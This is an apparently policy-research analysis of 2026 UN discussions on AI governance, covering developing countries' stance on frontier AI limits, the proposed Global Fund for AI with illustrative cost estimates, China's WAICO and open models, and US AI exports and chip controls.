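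*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for the Brookings Institution, summarises the Scientific Panel's preliminary report. The Panel found that the United States has roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15 percent. It also found that the AI divide comes from both unequal access to the technology and unequal capacity to influence how it develops.

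The G77 said in July that the Panel's report confirmed what developing countries had been saying about concentration. The G77 did not mention the Panel's findings on safety. According to Tanner and colleagues, the Panel reported that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. The Panel also warned that by the time evidence of harm is clear, it may be too late to act. Its co-chairs made no policy recommendations, so each government could choose the findings that suited it.

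If only a few companies can train the most capable AI systems, limits on frontier AI are easier to enforce because regulators have only those companies to deal with. The G77 instead concludes from this concentration that the capacity should spread. Both could be right, but spreading the capacity to train such systems would give inspectors more places to visit. Wider access to finished systems would make enforcement less difficult than that.

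Costa Rica's representative raised another difficulty in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, another automatic transcript from Geneva. She counted 59 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and 13 from everywhere else. She argued that the countries with the most computing power also have the most influence over which risks experts measure, which tests count and whose certificates others accept. Any agreement on limits for frontier AI would depend on such tests, and a government that had no part in designing them might well suspect that they protect the leading companies from competition.

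### What the 1,500 submissions show

Only governments put capacity-building first in their written submissions to the Geneva meeting, while most other groups put safety first. More than 500 submissions asked for the process to continue after July, according to the South African news site IT-Online.

Given how the UN collected the answers, they don't support the conclusion that governments, or at least those of developing countries, care less about safety than everyone else does.

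The submissions came from an open call, described in IISD's *UN calls for inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, so respondents were self-selected. The form, as completed by the OECD (2026), let respondents pick up to four of the seven themes in resolution 79/325 as their priorities for "urgent action and active engagement by your entity", but did not ask them to rank their choices. The UN's ranking was probably a count of how often each category of respondent picked each theme, though the reported result doesn't include the method.

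If so, a small difference could have decided the order. If 100 governments replied, and 80 picked capacity-building and 78 picked safety, capacity-building would come first even though most governments had picked both. The question was also about each respondent's own work, so a ministry that runs training courses but cannot test AI systems might pick capacity-building even if it worried more about safety.

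The theme "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI" is also broad. A respondent might pick it out of concern about faulty medical software, online fraud or loss of control over advanced systems, so votes for it from companies and civil society don't show support for limits on frontier AI either.

The reported result does not separate developed from developing governments. Someone could count the two groups separately, since the form asked for each respondent's region and category, and the UN's website has a page for the submissions. Until then, the result is consistent with the G77's statements but adds little to them.

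Civil society groups from the South also wrote about safety, so this is not a simple division between North and South. In its answer, the Global Digital Justice Forum discussed safety first and criticised reliance on voluntary measures. In its submission to the Dialogue on the form that UN ODET circulated, the Global South Alliance wanted governments to agree on "AI red lines", meaning applications and practices that are unacceptable because of their risks to human rights, democracy and society. Like the moratorium that both networks proposed, these lines would restrict how people use AI without limiting its general capability.

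### Have any developing countries called for binding rules?

A joint statement by the G77's 134 countries can leave out what individual members want. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) notes that the group's July statement doesn't mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Uruguay delivered that statement, but its national statement called for AI grounded in international human rights law. Some members might likewise support limits on frontier AI that the bloc has never mentioned.

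National speeches are therefore better evidence. Twenty G77 members spoke in the government session on the second afternoon in Geneva, including Senegal, which spoke for a network on capacity-building. Other governments had spoken the day before, so these speeches are a sample. None of the twenty proposed a limit on training or releasing the most capable systems. Most asked for infrastructure, skills or money.

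Bahrain went furthest towards a treaty. Its minister said it was working with the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body based in Riyadh, and leading "exploratory work for initiating a study" for a global AI treaty initiative. The initiative is meant to strengthen cooperation on AI risks and encourage compatible approaches to safety, while respecting national policy priorities. The minister didn't say whether a treaty would impose duties on developers or apply specifically to the most capable systems. Still, this is a developing country's proposal for a treaty on AI risk, and Bahrain is also a Gulf state with an interest in hosting data centres.

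Mali called AI a systemic risk as well as a historic opportunity, and asked for an international framework with "clear international rules" to protect developing countries' rights and their control over data. Its other concerns were biased systems, missing skills and unreliable electricity. Mali wants rules that bind the powerful, but these would cover data and representation rather than set limits on advanced AI.

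Somalia said that no country or regional bloc could govern AI effectively on its own. India warned against letting technology "outrun diplomacy", but said that countries of the South must first close their capacity gaps to take a meaningful part in governance. The Maldives asked the countries at the frontier to build the technology "as a bridge, not as a wall". These remarks could lead into an argument for either limits or access, but all three speakers went on to talk mainly about cooperation and access.

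Singapore, a G77 member, takes the risks of advanced AI seriously, but it didn't ask for limits in Geneva. Its minister told the meeting that much about these risks was still unknown. Singapore has hosted an international exchange of safety researchers, who produced a list of research priorities, and it is working on standard methods for testing AI systems.

Some speakers were more worried about the rules they would have to follow themselves. Indonesia's minister ended her speech with "capacity before compliance". Malawi's minister complained that his country lacked scale but had to meet the same high standards as others, so it had to either accept unacceptable risks or be left behind. An agreement that bound only the developers of the most capable systems would avoid this objection, as long as it did not impose administrative duties on everyone else.

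Indonesia does regulate technology companies, though its phrase might suggest otherwise. The same minister described a rule, enacted in 2025, that keeps children under 16 off high-risk digital platforms. Platforms had reportedly closed five million accounts in five months. Indonesia was willing to impose rules on large companies when it could see the harm at home and had the power to enforce them, but it has no comparable power over a training run in California.

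The most practical proposal from a developing country came from Costa Rica, which co-chaired the session on safety. Before the New York meeting, it wanted governments to work on shared terms, comparable risk classifications, compatible incident reports, and tests in many languages. Countries could introduce these at different speeds, depending on their institutions' capacity. Costa Rica did not suggest a ceiling on advanced AI, but an agreement with one could not work without most of these measures.

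The clearest call in Geneva for rules on frontier systems came from the UN itself. Another co-chair of the safety session, from the industry and civil society group Partnership on AI, recalled that Secretary-General António Guterres had asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them. Guterres also wanted guaranteed access for developing countries, according to Tanner and colleagues. In its July statement, the G77 supported guaranteed access but did not comment on the baselines or verification.

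### What the chairs thought governments agreed on

The chairs of the Geneva meeting, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published their summary on 8 September 2026. As UN ODET sets them out, the four areas of emerging convergence were:

- AI can help development, provided that governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access;
- closing divides in computing power, data, skills and institutions will take investment and cooperation;
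- governments must respect human rights, and protect children in particular, throughout the life of an AI system;
- no government or company can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to make different approaches compatible.

The items on the chairs' list roughly follow the meeting's four subjects. The session on safe, secure and trustworthy AI also covered the compatibility of national rules. The list includes compatibility but has no separate item on safety, and it contains nothing on testing the most capable systems before release or restricting them.

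The chairs listed human rights as a point of convergence, but the scholars at EJIL: Talk! concluded from the national statements that governments are divided over the need for a rights-based approach. This is not simply a disagreement between richer and poorer countries, because Japan and Türkiye also left human rights out of their statements. The same scholars thought that universal access to AI, together with the ability to set conditions on it, was the only recurring theme that could produce commitments. They found very little in the statements about where governments might prevent AI from becoming a threat to peace or security.

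The chairs recorded differences over the scope, priorities and form of AI governance, which leave nearly everything about frontier limits unsettled. The Center on International Cooperation attributes part of the difficulty to the inclusion of every country, which gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but makes agreement on substance harder. Child protection stood out among the themes the chairs reported. It is an easier subject for a universal meeting because most governments already restrict what companies may do to children, whereas hardly any restrict how capable an AI model may be.

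### Votes on autonomous weapons

Developing countries have asked for binding limits in one field of AI, autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. In February 2023, Latin American and Caribbean governments meeting in Belén, Costa Rica, called for urgent negotiations on a legally binding treaty. West African governments did the same in Freetown, Sierra Leone, in April 2024.

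The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on lethal autonomous weapons, 78/241, in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Even if every state outside the G77 had voted in favour, about 90 of the 152 votes would still have come from the bloc. India and Mali voted against, as did Russia and Belarus. China, Iran, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were among the abstainers. A year later the Assembly adopted another resolution, 79/62, by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions.

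The first resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and report on them, and the second arranged consultations in New York, but neither banned anything. A government can vote for talks without committing to binding rules, so the regional calls for a treaty are better evidence that many developing countries want such rules.

This support is relevant to frontier limits because it shows that many developing countries will back restraints that fall mostly on stronger states, and do so without asking for technology or money in return. They gave it even though Russia was opposed and China abstained.

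But few developing countries make advanced autonomous weapons, and a ban on them would not take anything away from a health ministry. Their governments can also easily imagine such weapons being used against their own people. The dangers of more capable civilian AI systems are less familiar, and experts disagree about how likely they are. A limit on the most capable general-purpose models could also deny developing countries benefits they want, because a model that helps an attacker may also help a clinic or a farm.

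The law also differs. Weapons negotiators are discussing what a machine may do in an attack, and they can build on humanitarian law and earlier treaties against landmines and cluster munitions. Limits on frontier AI would restrict the making of a civilian product before anyone has used it, and international law has much less precedent for that. Different diplomats also handle the two subjects, and the General Assembly's four main texts on AI exclude military uses.

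In the 2023 vote on the weapons resolution, India broke with the majority and opposed even the start of a UN process. It has a large defence industry and ambitions in AI. Two Gulf states with money to buy advanced systems abstained. If frontier limits came to a vote, the G77 might divide in a similar way, with the most support among countries that have the least to give up. Mali does not fit this pattern. It also voted against the resolution, but less than three years later it asked in Geneva for clear international rules on AI.

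## What would meeting the demands cost, and who would pay?

The main UN proposal is a Global Fund for AI, with initial commitments of $1–3 billion. That could plausibly give the poorest countries a basic ability to use and adapt AI. It would not provide the electricity grids, the African data centres or the freer trade in chips that other G77 members want. In late November 2026 the fund was still a proposal, and every suggested way of financing it relied on voluntary contributions.

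### What the Advisory Body proposed

The fund comes from the final report of the High-level Advisory Body. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) lists five uses for the money:

- shared computing, so that developers from countries without enough of it can train and adapt models;
- tools for testing models, and "sandboxes", controlled settings in which developers can try them out;
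- governance and safety tools that any country could use;
- data sets and research for the UN's development goals;
- a library of models and data sets for the same goals.

The Body thought a "relatively modest fund" could provide enough shared compute to train small and medium-sized models, such as one for teaching farmers in their own language. Users would take turns on the machines and pay fees towards their upkeep. The Body gave no cost estimate. It ruled out anything larger, and called it unrealistic to promise compute that even the richest countries and companies struggle to get. The aim was to "put a floor under the AI divide", which would help Lesotho but do little for India or Brazil.

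The Body wanted the fund to have independent management and a board drawn from governments, companies, philanthropy, civil society and UN agencies, with scientific advice from groups such as the Scientific Panel. It hoped cooperation would ease geopolitical rivalry and encourage countries with different rules to develop common ones. The shared machines could come with built-in security and safety tests, but recipients would not have to support any limit on frontier AI.

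The Body proposed that companies could contribute in kind as well as in cash, by providing training programmes, computing time, models and data sets at less than the market price. Its proposal has no rule for valuing these contributions, so companies could easily exaggerate them. A cloud company that sold $100 million of computing time for $70 million might claim to have given $30 million, though the discount would cost it far less if the machines would otherwise have been idle.

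### The Secretary-General's "minimum irreducible AI capacity"

The Compact had reduced the fund to a request for "voluntary financing options", and the Secretary-General answered in July 2025 with report A/79/966. The report is built around a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", the least a country needs to start using AI for itself. That minimum consists of some skills, compute, data and models, plus a national AI strategy and links with other countries.

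The report sorts countries into five tiers. Tier 0 countries have weak infrastructure, little expertise and usually no AI strategy, while tier 4 countries train their own large models. To move from tier 0 to tier 1, a country would need the minimum capacity and a national AI centre to manage shared resources and lead training. For compute, the Secretary-General suggested a small local facility supplemented by cloud services, because private investors are unlikely to earn a return there.

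He proposed $1–3 billion to move a "cohort" of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 within two to four years and help some towards tier 2. He did not say how many countries the cohort would include, or how many chips and staff the minimum requires. He expected the minimum to be of "similar scale" everywhere at first, although tier 0 presumably includes both tiny islands and countries with tens of millions of people. Without a cost per country, nobody can check whether the target is too high or too low.

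The report gives more detail on the gaps in existing support. In 2024, 59 percent of UN members and 84 percent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy. Even if the $60 billion fund promised in Kigali covered all of Africa, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere, ten of them least developed countries, might still get nothing from recent funding announcements. Several of these announcements also had no clear source of money.

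The gap between poor countries and the frontier would remain even if the fund succeeded. *Financing the AI Triad* (2026), an Oxford white paper, notes that the compute needed for a given AI capability has fallen over time, while the compute used to train the most advanced models keeps growing exponentially. A fixed sum should therefore buy more AI capability each year but still leave its recipients further behind the leaders.

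### The financing options

The Secretary-General set out several ways to raise money, some for the fund itself and others that could work without it.

| Option | Where the money would come from | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Grants through a Global Fund | Mostly governments and foundations | Health and education programmes rely on the same donors |
| Share of technology transactions | Large platforms would donate 0.01–0.05 percent of the value | No company has to join |
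| Share of digital asset transactions | Cryptocurrency exchanges and similar services | Income would rise and fall with the market |
| Co-financing | Development bank loans alongside the fund's grants | Poor countries would have to repay the loans |
| AI development bonds | Investors would pay at once, and donors would repay them over many years | Chips would be out of date before donors finished paying |
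| Debt swaps | Creditors would cancel debt if the debtor invested an equal amount in AI | The debtor would still have to find the money to invest |
| Blended finance | Grants would cover some of the risk for private investors in local AI companies | The poorest countries have few such companies |

The share of technology transactions would need a very large base to raise $3 billion. Companies' transactions would have to total $6 trillion at a rate of 0.05 percent, or $30 trillion at 0.01 percent. The report does not define which transactions would count.

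The bonds follow a model that worked for Gavi, the vaccine alliance. Governments made legally binding pledges to fund Gavi over 10 to 20 years, and the World Bank turned these into bonds. This let Gavi spend the money early and nearly doubled its funding in its first five years. The Secretary-General thought such bonds would suit data centres. They would suit the buildings and power lines better than the chips, which the Advisory Body warned can go out of date quickly.

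He also borrowed an idea from the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which releases money as countries reach agreed targets. This would reassure donors, but a country in tier 0 may need money before it can achieve anything measurable.

For gifts in kind, the report suggests a service to match countries with companies that would provide computing credits or training at or below cost, or below the market price, "in exchange for access to emerging markets and talent pools". Donors may find this attractive, but it is close to what the African Union and the South Centre fear, because countries that train their staff on one company's free credits may later have to pay that company's prices.

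### Why every option is voluntary

The Compact's wording did not give the Secretary-General a mandate to propose a levy, and the General Assembly could not have imposed one on companies or governments. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, is a treaty, and it requires its richer parties to contribute to a fund for replacing ozone-depleting chemicals.

The Assembly can make members pay into the UN's regular budget, which is roughly $3.5 billion a year. Adding $1 billion would raise it by more than a quarter, and developing countries would have to pay their share of the increase.

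The report cites as precedents the funds that extend telephone networks to remote areas and a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006 for Unitaid, a global health agency. Where governments have introduced these schemes, telephone companies and passengers generally have to pay, whereas the voluntary approach would not require anyone to contribute. Even with compulsory payment, Unitaid's charge has raised only about $130 million a year on average. At that rate, raising $3 billion would take more than 20 years.

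### What had happened by November 2026

The Group of 77 welcomed the report in January 2026, and in July it asked governments to put the options into practice. But the UN's online tracker for the Compact lists only one milestone for the funding paragraph, the submission of the Secretary-General's report, and marks it "Completed".

Guterres told a conference in Shanghai on 17 July that he would soon present recommendations for the fund, and he asked governments for their support (Berker 2026, *UN chief urges inclusive global governance for AI*). He was still calling for the fund in September (dpa-AFX, *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI*).

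The next opportunity was an AI safety summit in Bridgetown on 23 November, which the UN and Barbados co-hosted. Organisers expected pledges but did not plan to negotiate a text, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. By then the goal for initial commitments was about $3 billion, the top of the original range. The hosts' closing declaration contained no firm financial commitments or names of donors to the fund, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* (2026). Individual governments or companies may have made promises outside the declaration.

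The declaration called on governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the South. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that participants proposed shared regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most often used for AI. They also urged support for an initiative to keep frontier AI models under human control. Xinhua doesn't report that anyone made access to AI conditional on restraint, or the reverse.

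A cheaper recommendation, made by Guterres in his 2025 report, has moved faster. He invited governments to create centres for exchange and cooperation on AI and let the UN link them. A UN-promoted network for this purpose began in Geneva in July 2026, the day before the first Global Dialogue, according to *Global AI Governance Takes Center Stage*. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reported that the network had 27 centres in five regions by the Bridgetown summit. A government can join by offering a centre it already pays for, so the number of centres is a poor measure of how much new help poor countries are getting.

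Some donors prefer to work outside the UN fund. Gulf News' *AI investment boom leaves social impact behind* describes a September meeting in New York where Emirati officials, foundations and companies discussed paying for local-language data, shared infrastructure and skills. A white paper launched there put venture capital investment in AI at $258.7 billion in 2025. The $3 billion that Guterres wants is about 1.2 percent of that, so the industry has enough money and the obstacle is willingness to pay.

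### A worked example: 1,000 accelerators

Suppose the fund paid for a shared regional centre with 1,000 AI accelerators (GPUs and similar chips). The Secretary-General's report contains no prices for chips, power or staff, so the prices below are round numbers assumed for illustration.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 1,000 at $35,000 each | $35 million |
| Servers, networking and storage | $15,000 per accelerator | $15 million |
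| Building, power supply and cooling | 1.5 megawatts at $10 million per megawatt | $15 million |
| **Total to buy** | | **$65 million** |
| Electricity | 1.5 megawatts all year at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour | $2 million a year |
| Staff | 40 people at $50,000 each | $2 million a year |
| Maintenance, spare parts and internet connection | 8 percent of the price of the equipment | $4 million a year |
| **Total to run** | | **$8 million a year** |

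On these assumptions, the centre would cost $73 million to buy and run for its first year, or $97 million over four years, the longest period in the Secretary-General's plan. These totals exclude land, import duties, inflation and replacement chips.

If the whole fund were spent on such centres, $1 billion to $3 billion would pay for 10 to 30 of them for four years. If accelerators cost twice as much and maintenance costs rose in proportion to equipment prices, the fund could pay for roughly 7 to 21. But it is also meant to pay for skills, data and national strategies. If a third of the money went to computing, the fund could support 3 to 10 centres at the original prices.

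The Advisory Body suggested at least one or two centres in each region of the world. Two centres in each of five regions would cost $970 million, which is almost all of a $1 billion fund but about a third of a $3 billion one. The higher target therefore seems more realistic if the plan includes regional computing.

#### What would each country get?

The UN listed 44 least developed countries when the Secretary-General published his report. If a $1 billion fund were split equally among them with no administrative costs, each would get about $23 million. A $3 billion fund would give each about $68 million. Spread over four years, these amounts come to $5.7 million and $17 million a year. If the money were split among all 92 states that the UN counts as vulnerable, which include small islands and landlocked countries, each would get $11 million to $33 million in total.

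At the prices above, $23 million would pay for a national centre with 40 staff for four years ($8 million) and 100 accelerators with their servers ($5 million), leaving nearly $10 million for premises, electricity, training and data. This modest programme would roughly provide the minimum capacity, which suggests that $1–3 billion is about the right order of magnitude for the least developed countries. The budget would not cover rural internet connections or new power stations.

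#### What could a regional centre do?

The Advisory Body knew of a company in the South that had spent $70 million on a three-month training run for a large language model. If the company rented its chips at $3 an hour each, which is another assumption, it bought about 23 million chip-hours. The regional centre would need almost four years to supply that many, if its chips were busy 70 percent of the time. The centre could adapt existing models and train small ones, as the Body intended, but it could not compete with frontier companies, so it would pose little difficulty for an agreement on frontier limits.

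The Body added that owning the chips would have cost many times less than renting them, but the example doesn't support this. If buyers write off the centre over four years, each hour of use costs about $4, which is more than the assumed rent. Buying may not save money, but it makes sense where cloud services are expensive or unavailable, or where a government wants to keep its data in the country.

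### Would the money arrive, and would it do any good?

#### Aid budgets are falling

Several of the largest donors, including the United States and Britain, have made or announced deep cuts to foreign aid since early 2025. A health minister might reasonably object to an AI fund that competes with vaccines for the remaining aid.

Guterres answered in the 2025 report that cutting back on AI now would be short-sighted, because countries that gain access to AI will become new markets. He also hoped for money from companies and creditors, but this is only a partial answer, since his plan makes governments and foundations the "backbone" of the fund.

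The sum is small enough for donors to afford. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002, or nearly $3 billion a year. But donors could take the money from other aid, which would leave poor countries no better off overall. A useful pledge would have to add to existing aid, and the Secretary-General's report contains no test for whether a pledge does so.

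#### A new fund would duplicate existing ones

The UN already has the Joint SDG Fund, which supports digital projects, and its agencies run their own AI programmes, such as the International Telecommunication Union's AI Skills Coalition, which has 50 partners. The Secretary-General himself listed duplicated administration and competition between funds among the risks, and in 2024 the G77 was wary of new bodies for similar reasons.

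The case for a new fund is that existing ones have limited expertise in AI, struggle to raise private money and do not always pay governments directly, according to the Advisory Body. The clearest gap in existing funding is for the 48 vulnerable states outside Africa. If they alone shared the new fund, each would receive $21 million to $63 million.

Guterres also proposed a platform on which funders would compare plans, avoid overlaps and look for joint projects. It would need little money, and donors could start it before they agreed on a fund. It is a good first step, but donors could use it as an excuse not to create the fund. The platform could not pay for anything in a country that every funder has overlooked.

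#### Hardware could stand idle

The Advisory Body wrote that compute has no value without talent and data, and that AI needs reliable electricity and internet access. Power cuts are common in much of Africa, and trained staff may leave for better-paid work abroad.

In the example above, each hour of use costs about $4 when the chips are busy 70 percent of the time and about $14 when they are busy 20 percent of the time. The price of electricity matters much less. At $0.40 per kilowatt-hour, which might be the price of running on diesel, an hour at 70 percent use would still cost about $4.50. A fund should therefore choose a site with steady power and plenty of trained users over one that only has cheap electricity.

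Regional centres would help, because users in several countries could keep the machines busy. The centres would also bring together scarce specialists, including security staff. Head Topics reported that the UN's technology envoy, citing the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, said high-income countries have 500 computer security incident response teams and low-income countries have only six. The drawback is political, because only one country gets the building and the jobs, and the others may worry about sending their data abroad.

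This objection is a good reason to pay for people and connections before chips. It is a weaker argument against the fund as a whole, because the minimum capacity already includes skills and data.

#### Voluntary pledges are unreliable

A donor can promise money at a summit and change its mind after an election. Even the UN's work on the Compact has faced spending limits. Global Solutions Initiative's *How to make the UN's AI modalities resolution count* describes large cuts to UN staff and notes that the Assembly's budget advisers recommended phasing in the Compact's funding. The AI fund will also lose its most prominent supporter when Guterres's term ends in December 2026.

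The health funds show that voluntary funding can last. Governments didn't have to join Gavi's bond scheme, but their pledges were legally binding. An AI fund could use the same kind of pledge, which is the best remedy in the Secretary-General's report. But governments may be less willing to make 10- or 20-year commitments to a technology that changes every few months than to vaccines with a known benefit.

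Reliable funding matters more if the money is meant to buy support for frontier limits. Guterres suggested that the fund could be temporary and close once it had met its goals, but the limits might have to last for decades. After the fourth year, countries would still be keeping their side of the deal while their chips aged and they paid the $8 million annual bill for each regional centre themselves.

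## What are China, the United States and others already offering without a treaty?

Developing countries can already get AI models, some training and, if they can pay, computing power without accepting any limit on frontier AI. China offers courses, free models and membership of a new organisation in Shanghai. The United States sells complete AI systems and decides who may buy its best chips. Both attach terms on security, technical standards and markets, but none that limit how capable a system anyone may train. Much of what the two governments have announced has yet to arrive, but the free models can already be downloaded.

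### China's courses and open models

China presented its AI capacity-building plan in September 2024, at a meeting in New York that it organised with Zambia. Foreign minister Wang Yi promised ten training courses and seminars for developing countries by the end of 2025. In December 2024, China and Zambia started a Group of Friends on AI capacity-building at the UN. Such groups let states coordinate their positions informally but have no money to hand out. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional bloc led by China and Russia, welcomed both the plan and the group in a statement carried by GMT8 Press (2025).

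China's leader, Xi Jinping, made a larger offer in Shanghai in July 2026. According to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026), he announced 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars for developing countries, and cooperation with the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. If the other 133 members on the G77's list shared the places equally, each would get about 38. That many trainees could staff a small national AI centre if the courses were long enough, but a seminar place may mean only a week in Shanghai.

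Xi also promised AI application centres run with regional blocs, and a weather-warning system called MAZU for 30 countries. MAZU is a finished product that governments can use without training their own models. This is useful, but it makes those countries users of AI, and the G77 has said its members want to be more than users.

China's most valuable offer is its openly released models, because users need no permission beyond a licence. The news list in MITSMR Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* includes the release of Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

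A model that size is free to download but expensive to run. Even when heavily compressed to half a byte per parameter, it fills 1.4 terabytes of memory, which requires at least 18 accelerators with 80 gigabytes each. At the $50,000 per accelerator assumed earlier for chips and servers, the equipment would cost about $900,000, before electricity and staff. The regional centre with 1,000 accelerators could run dozens of copies. Smaller models need far less, so even a national centre with 100 accelerators could offer its users a lot.

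China has not published any requirement that recipients support its positions at the UN or regulate AI in a particular way. The drawback for recipients is more likely to come later, through technical standards. Anna Sytnik's *Интеллектуальное большинство* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, describes a long-standing Chinese policy of writing national standards into contracts and aid programmes around the world. Engineers who learn on Chinese systems will also find it easier to keep buying them.

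### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries, including China, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more countries that signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam.

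SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists all 37 signatories in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. About thirty of them are G77 members, including Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Lesotho, Pakistan, Senegal, South Africa and Zambia, so roughly a hundred G77 members had not signed. Since August, China's foreign ministry has referred to 38 founding members, so one more country seems to have joined after SESEC made its list.

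No G7 or EU country signed in July, as The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* points out. India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) also stayed out, although all four belong to BRICS. Bangladesh chose to be an observer, and Singapore was still considering its invitation when Sytnik wrote.

#### What can WAICO do?

WAICO is based on a treaty, but the treaty does not limit anyone's AI. It creates two permanent bodies, a council and a secretariat, and covers only civilian AI. Each member has one vote, according to Sytnik, who worked from the text that Russia's foreign ministry published. The council tries to reach consensus but can otherwise decide by a two-thirds majority.

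SESEC lists three priorities: building capacity, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN's work, including the Compact. The Russian government's description, reported by Interfax (2026), puts more weight on aligning technical standards, making systems work together and encouraging open source. Russia's deputy prime minister expected membership to help sell Russian AI abroad.

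None of these functions would let WAICO stop a company from training a dangerous model, although the agreement makes safety one of its aims and Xi called in Shanghai for AI to stay under human control. Sytnik notes that WAICO intends to help align rules and standards but has no permanent, independent body of scientific experts. Without one, it would have to rely on its members' experts, and China has far more than members such as Lesotho and Togo.

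#### Who pays?

The agreement provides for annual dues. If the council approves, WAICO may also take voluntary contributions from states, companies and individuals, and it can earn income from joint projects. According to Sytnik, the agreement does not cap any one donor's share or require a public register of receipts. It also does not specify how much money WAICO will have, so nobody can yet compare its funding with the $1–3 billion proposed for the UN fund.

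This weakens the promise of one vote per member. The other members could outvote China, but the organisation would hesitate to defy the host that provides most of its budget. Sytnik's criticisms are hard to dismiss as Western hostility, because Russia is a founding member and she sits on a Russian expert council on BRICS.

#### Is it working yet?

WAICO was still being set up in November 2026. China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November (Beijing Daily, 2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesperson said China was the first country to ratify and would now work to get the organisation running (Yicai, 2026). Russia's government accepted the agreement on 18 November (Vesti, 2026). The Russian business site Klerk (2026) says the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree and may have confused the two.

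On 17 July, the day after the signing, China's economic planning agency and foreign ministry held talks with WAICO's signatories on governance and industrial cooperation (张, 2026, *世界人工智能合作组织（WAICO）推进会成功召开*). At a later meeting in Beijing, Iran asked for fair and affordable access to computing power and models for all countries, and criticised unilateral coercive measures (Tehran Times, *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*). WAICO gives Iran another place to press its demand for access. China can supply technology that does not depend on American consent, though it cannot lift American sanctions.

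WAICO also gives its members some of the voice they want. António Guterres said at the launch conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Members have a formal vote in Shanghai, which the UN's Global Dialogue does not offer. But the United States is not a member, so the vote has no bearing on American companies. China's ambassador in Washington invited the United States to join before the November summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*.

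### American AI exports and chip licences

In an executive order on 23 July 2025, President Trump told the Commerce Department to set up an American AI Exports Program. Groups of American companies propose "full-stack" packages of chips, cloud services, data tools, models, security and applications for uses such as health or farming. The department selects the best proposals, and the government can support them with loans, guarantees and feasibility studies. One of the order's stated aims is to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries.

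The programme could meet several developing-country demands. A ministry could buy a working system instead of assembling one from parts, and an American loan could spread the cost. But the companies keep their technology, the borrower has to repay the loan, and the whole package must comply with American export controls. The more layers come from one group of suppliers, the harder it is to replace any of them.

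At India's AI summit in February 2026, American officials also announced a Tech Corps, which would send Peace Corps volunteers to help partner countries use American AI. They announced a World Bank fund and a plan to include partner countries' own leading companies in the export packages. Including local companies would make the packages more attractive to India or Kenya, because those companies would earn some of the money. These announcements do not show that any country has received a system.

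#### Who may buy the chips?

American chip rules have changed often. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a framework that would have capped sales of advanced chips to most of the world. The Trump administration announced its repeal in May, two days before companies had to comply. Under the older rules, which stayed in force, buyers in the Gulf, Central Asia and some other places needed a licence, while most African and Latin American buyers did not. Several of the countries whose buyers needed a licence, including Kazakhstan, Laos and Vietnam, later joined WAICO.

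For most poor countries, then, price and electricity were bigger obstacles than American law. Licences mattered more to countries that could afford large data centres. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised two state-backed companies, one in the UAE and one in Saudi Arabia, to each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements. A full order would be 35 times the size of the regional centre in the earlier example.

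These requirements are the closest thing in any current offer to a condition on frontier AI. They affect who can use powerful chips and what the buyer must report, and an agreement on frontier limits would need similar information. However, the United States alone sets the terms and can change them. MITSMR Middle East reported in a July 2026 headline that Washington had relaxed chip curbs for the UAE "following support in Iran conflict". If the headline gives the reason correctly, the UAE got better access because of its support in a war rather than because it made its data centres safer.

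China remains largely cut off from American AI chips. In January 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to consider some sales of Nvidia's older H200 chip to Chinese customers case by case. InfoCom reports that Nvidia still described itself as effectively excluded from China's data-centre computing market by the end of its 2026 financial year. Nvidia said its absence had helped competitors gain more customers and developers. Huawei, one of those competitors, showed a large AI computing system at the same Shanghai conference. If Huawei can make enough of these systems to export, American export licences will matter less to other countries.

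#### Does a country have to choose?

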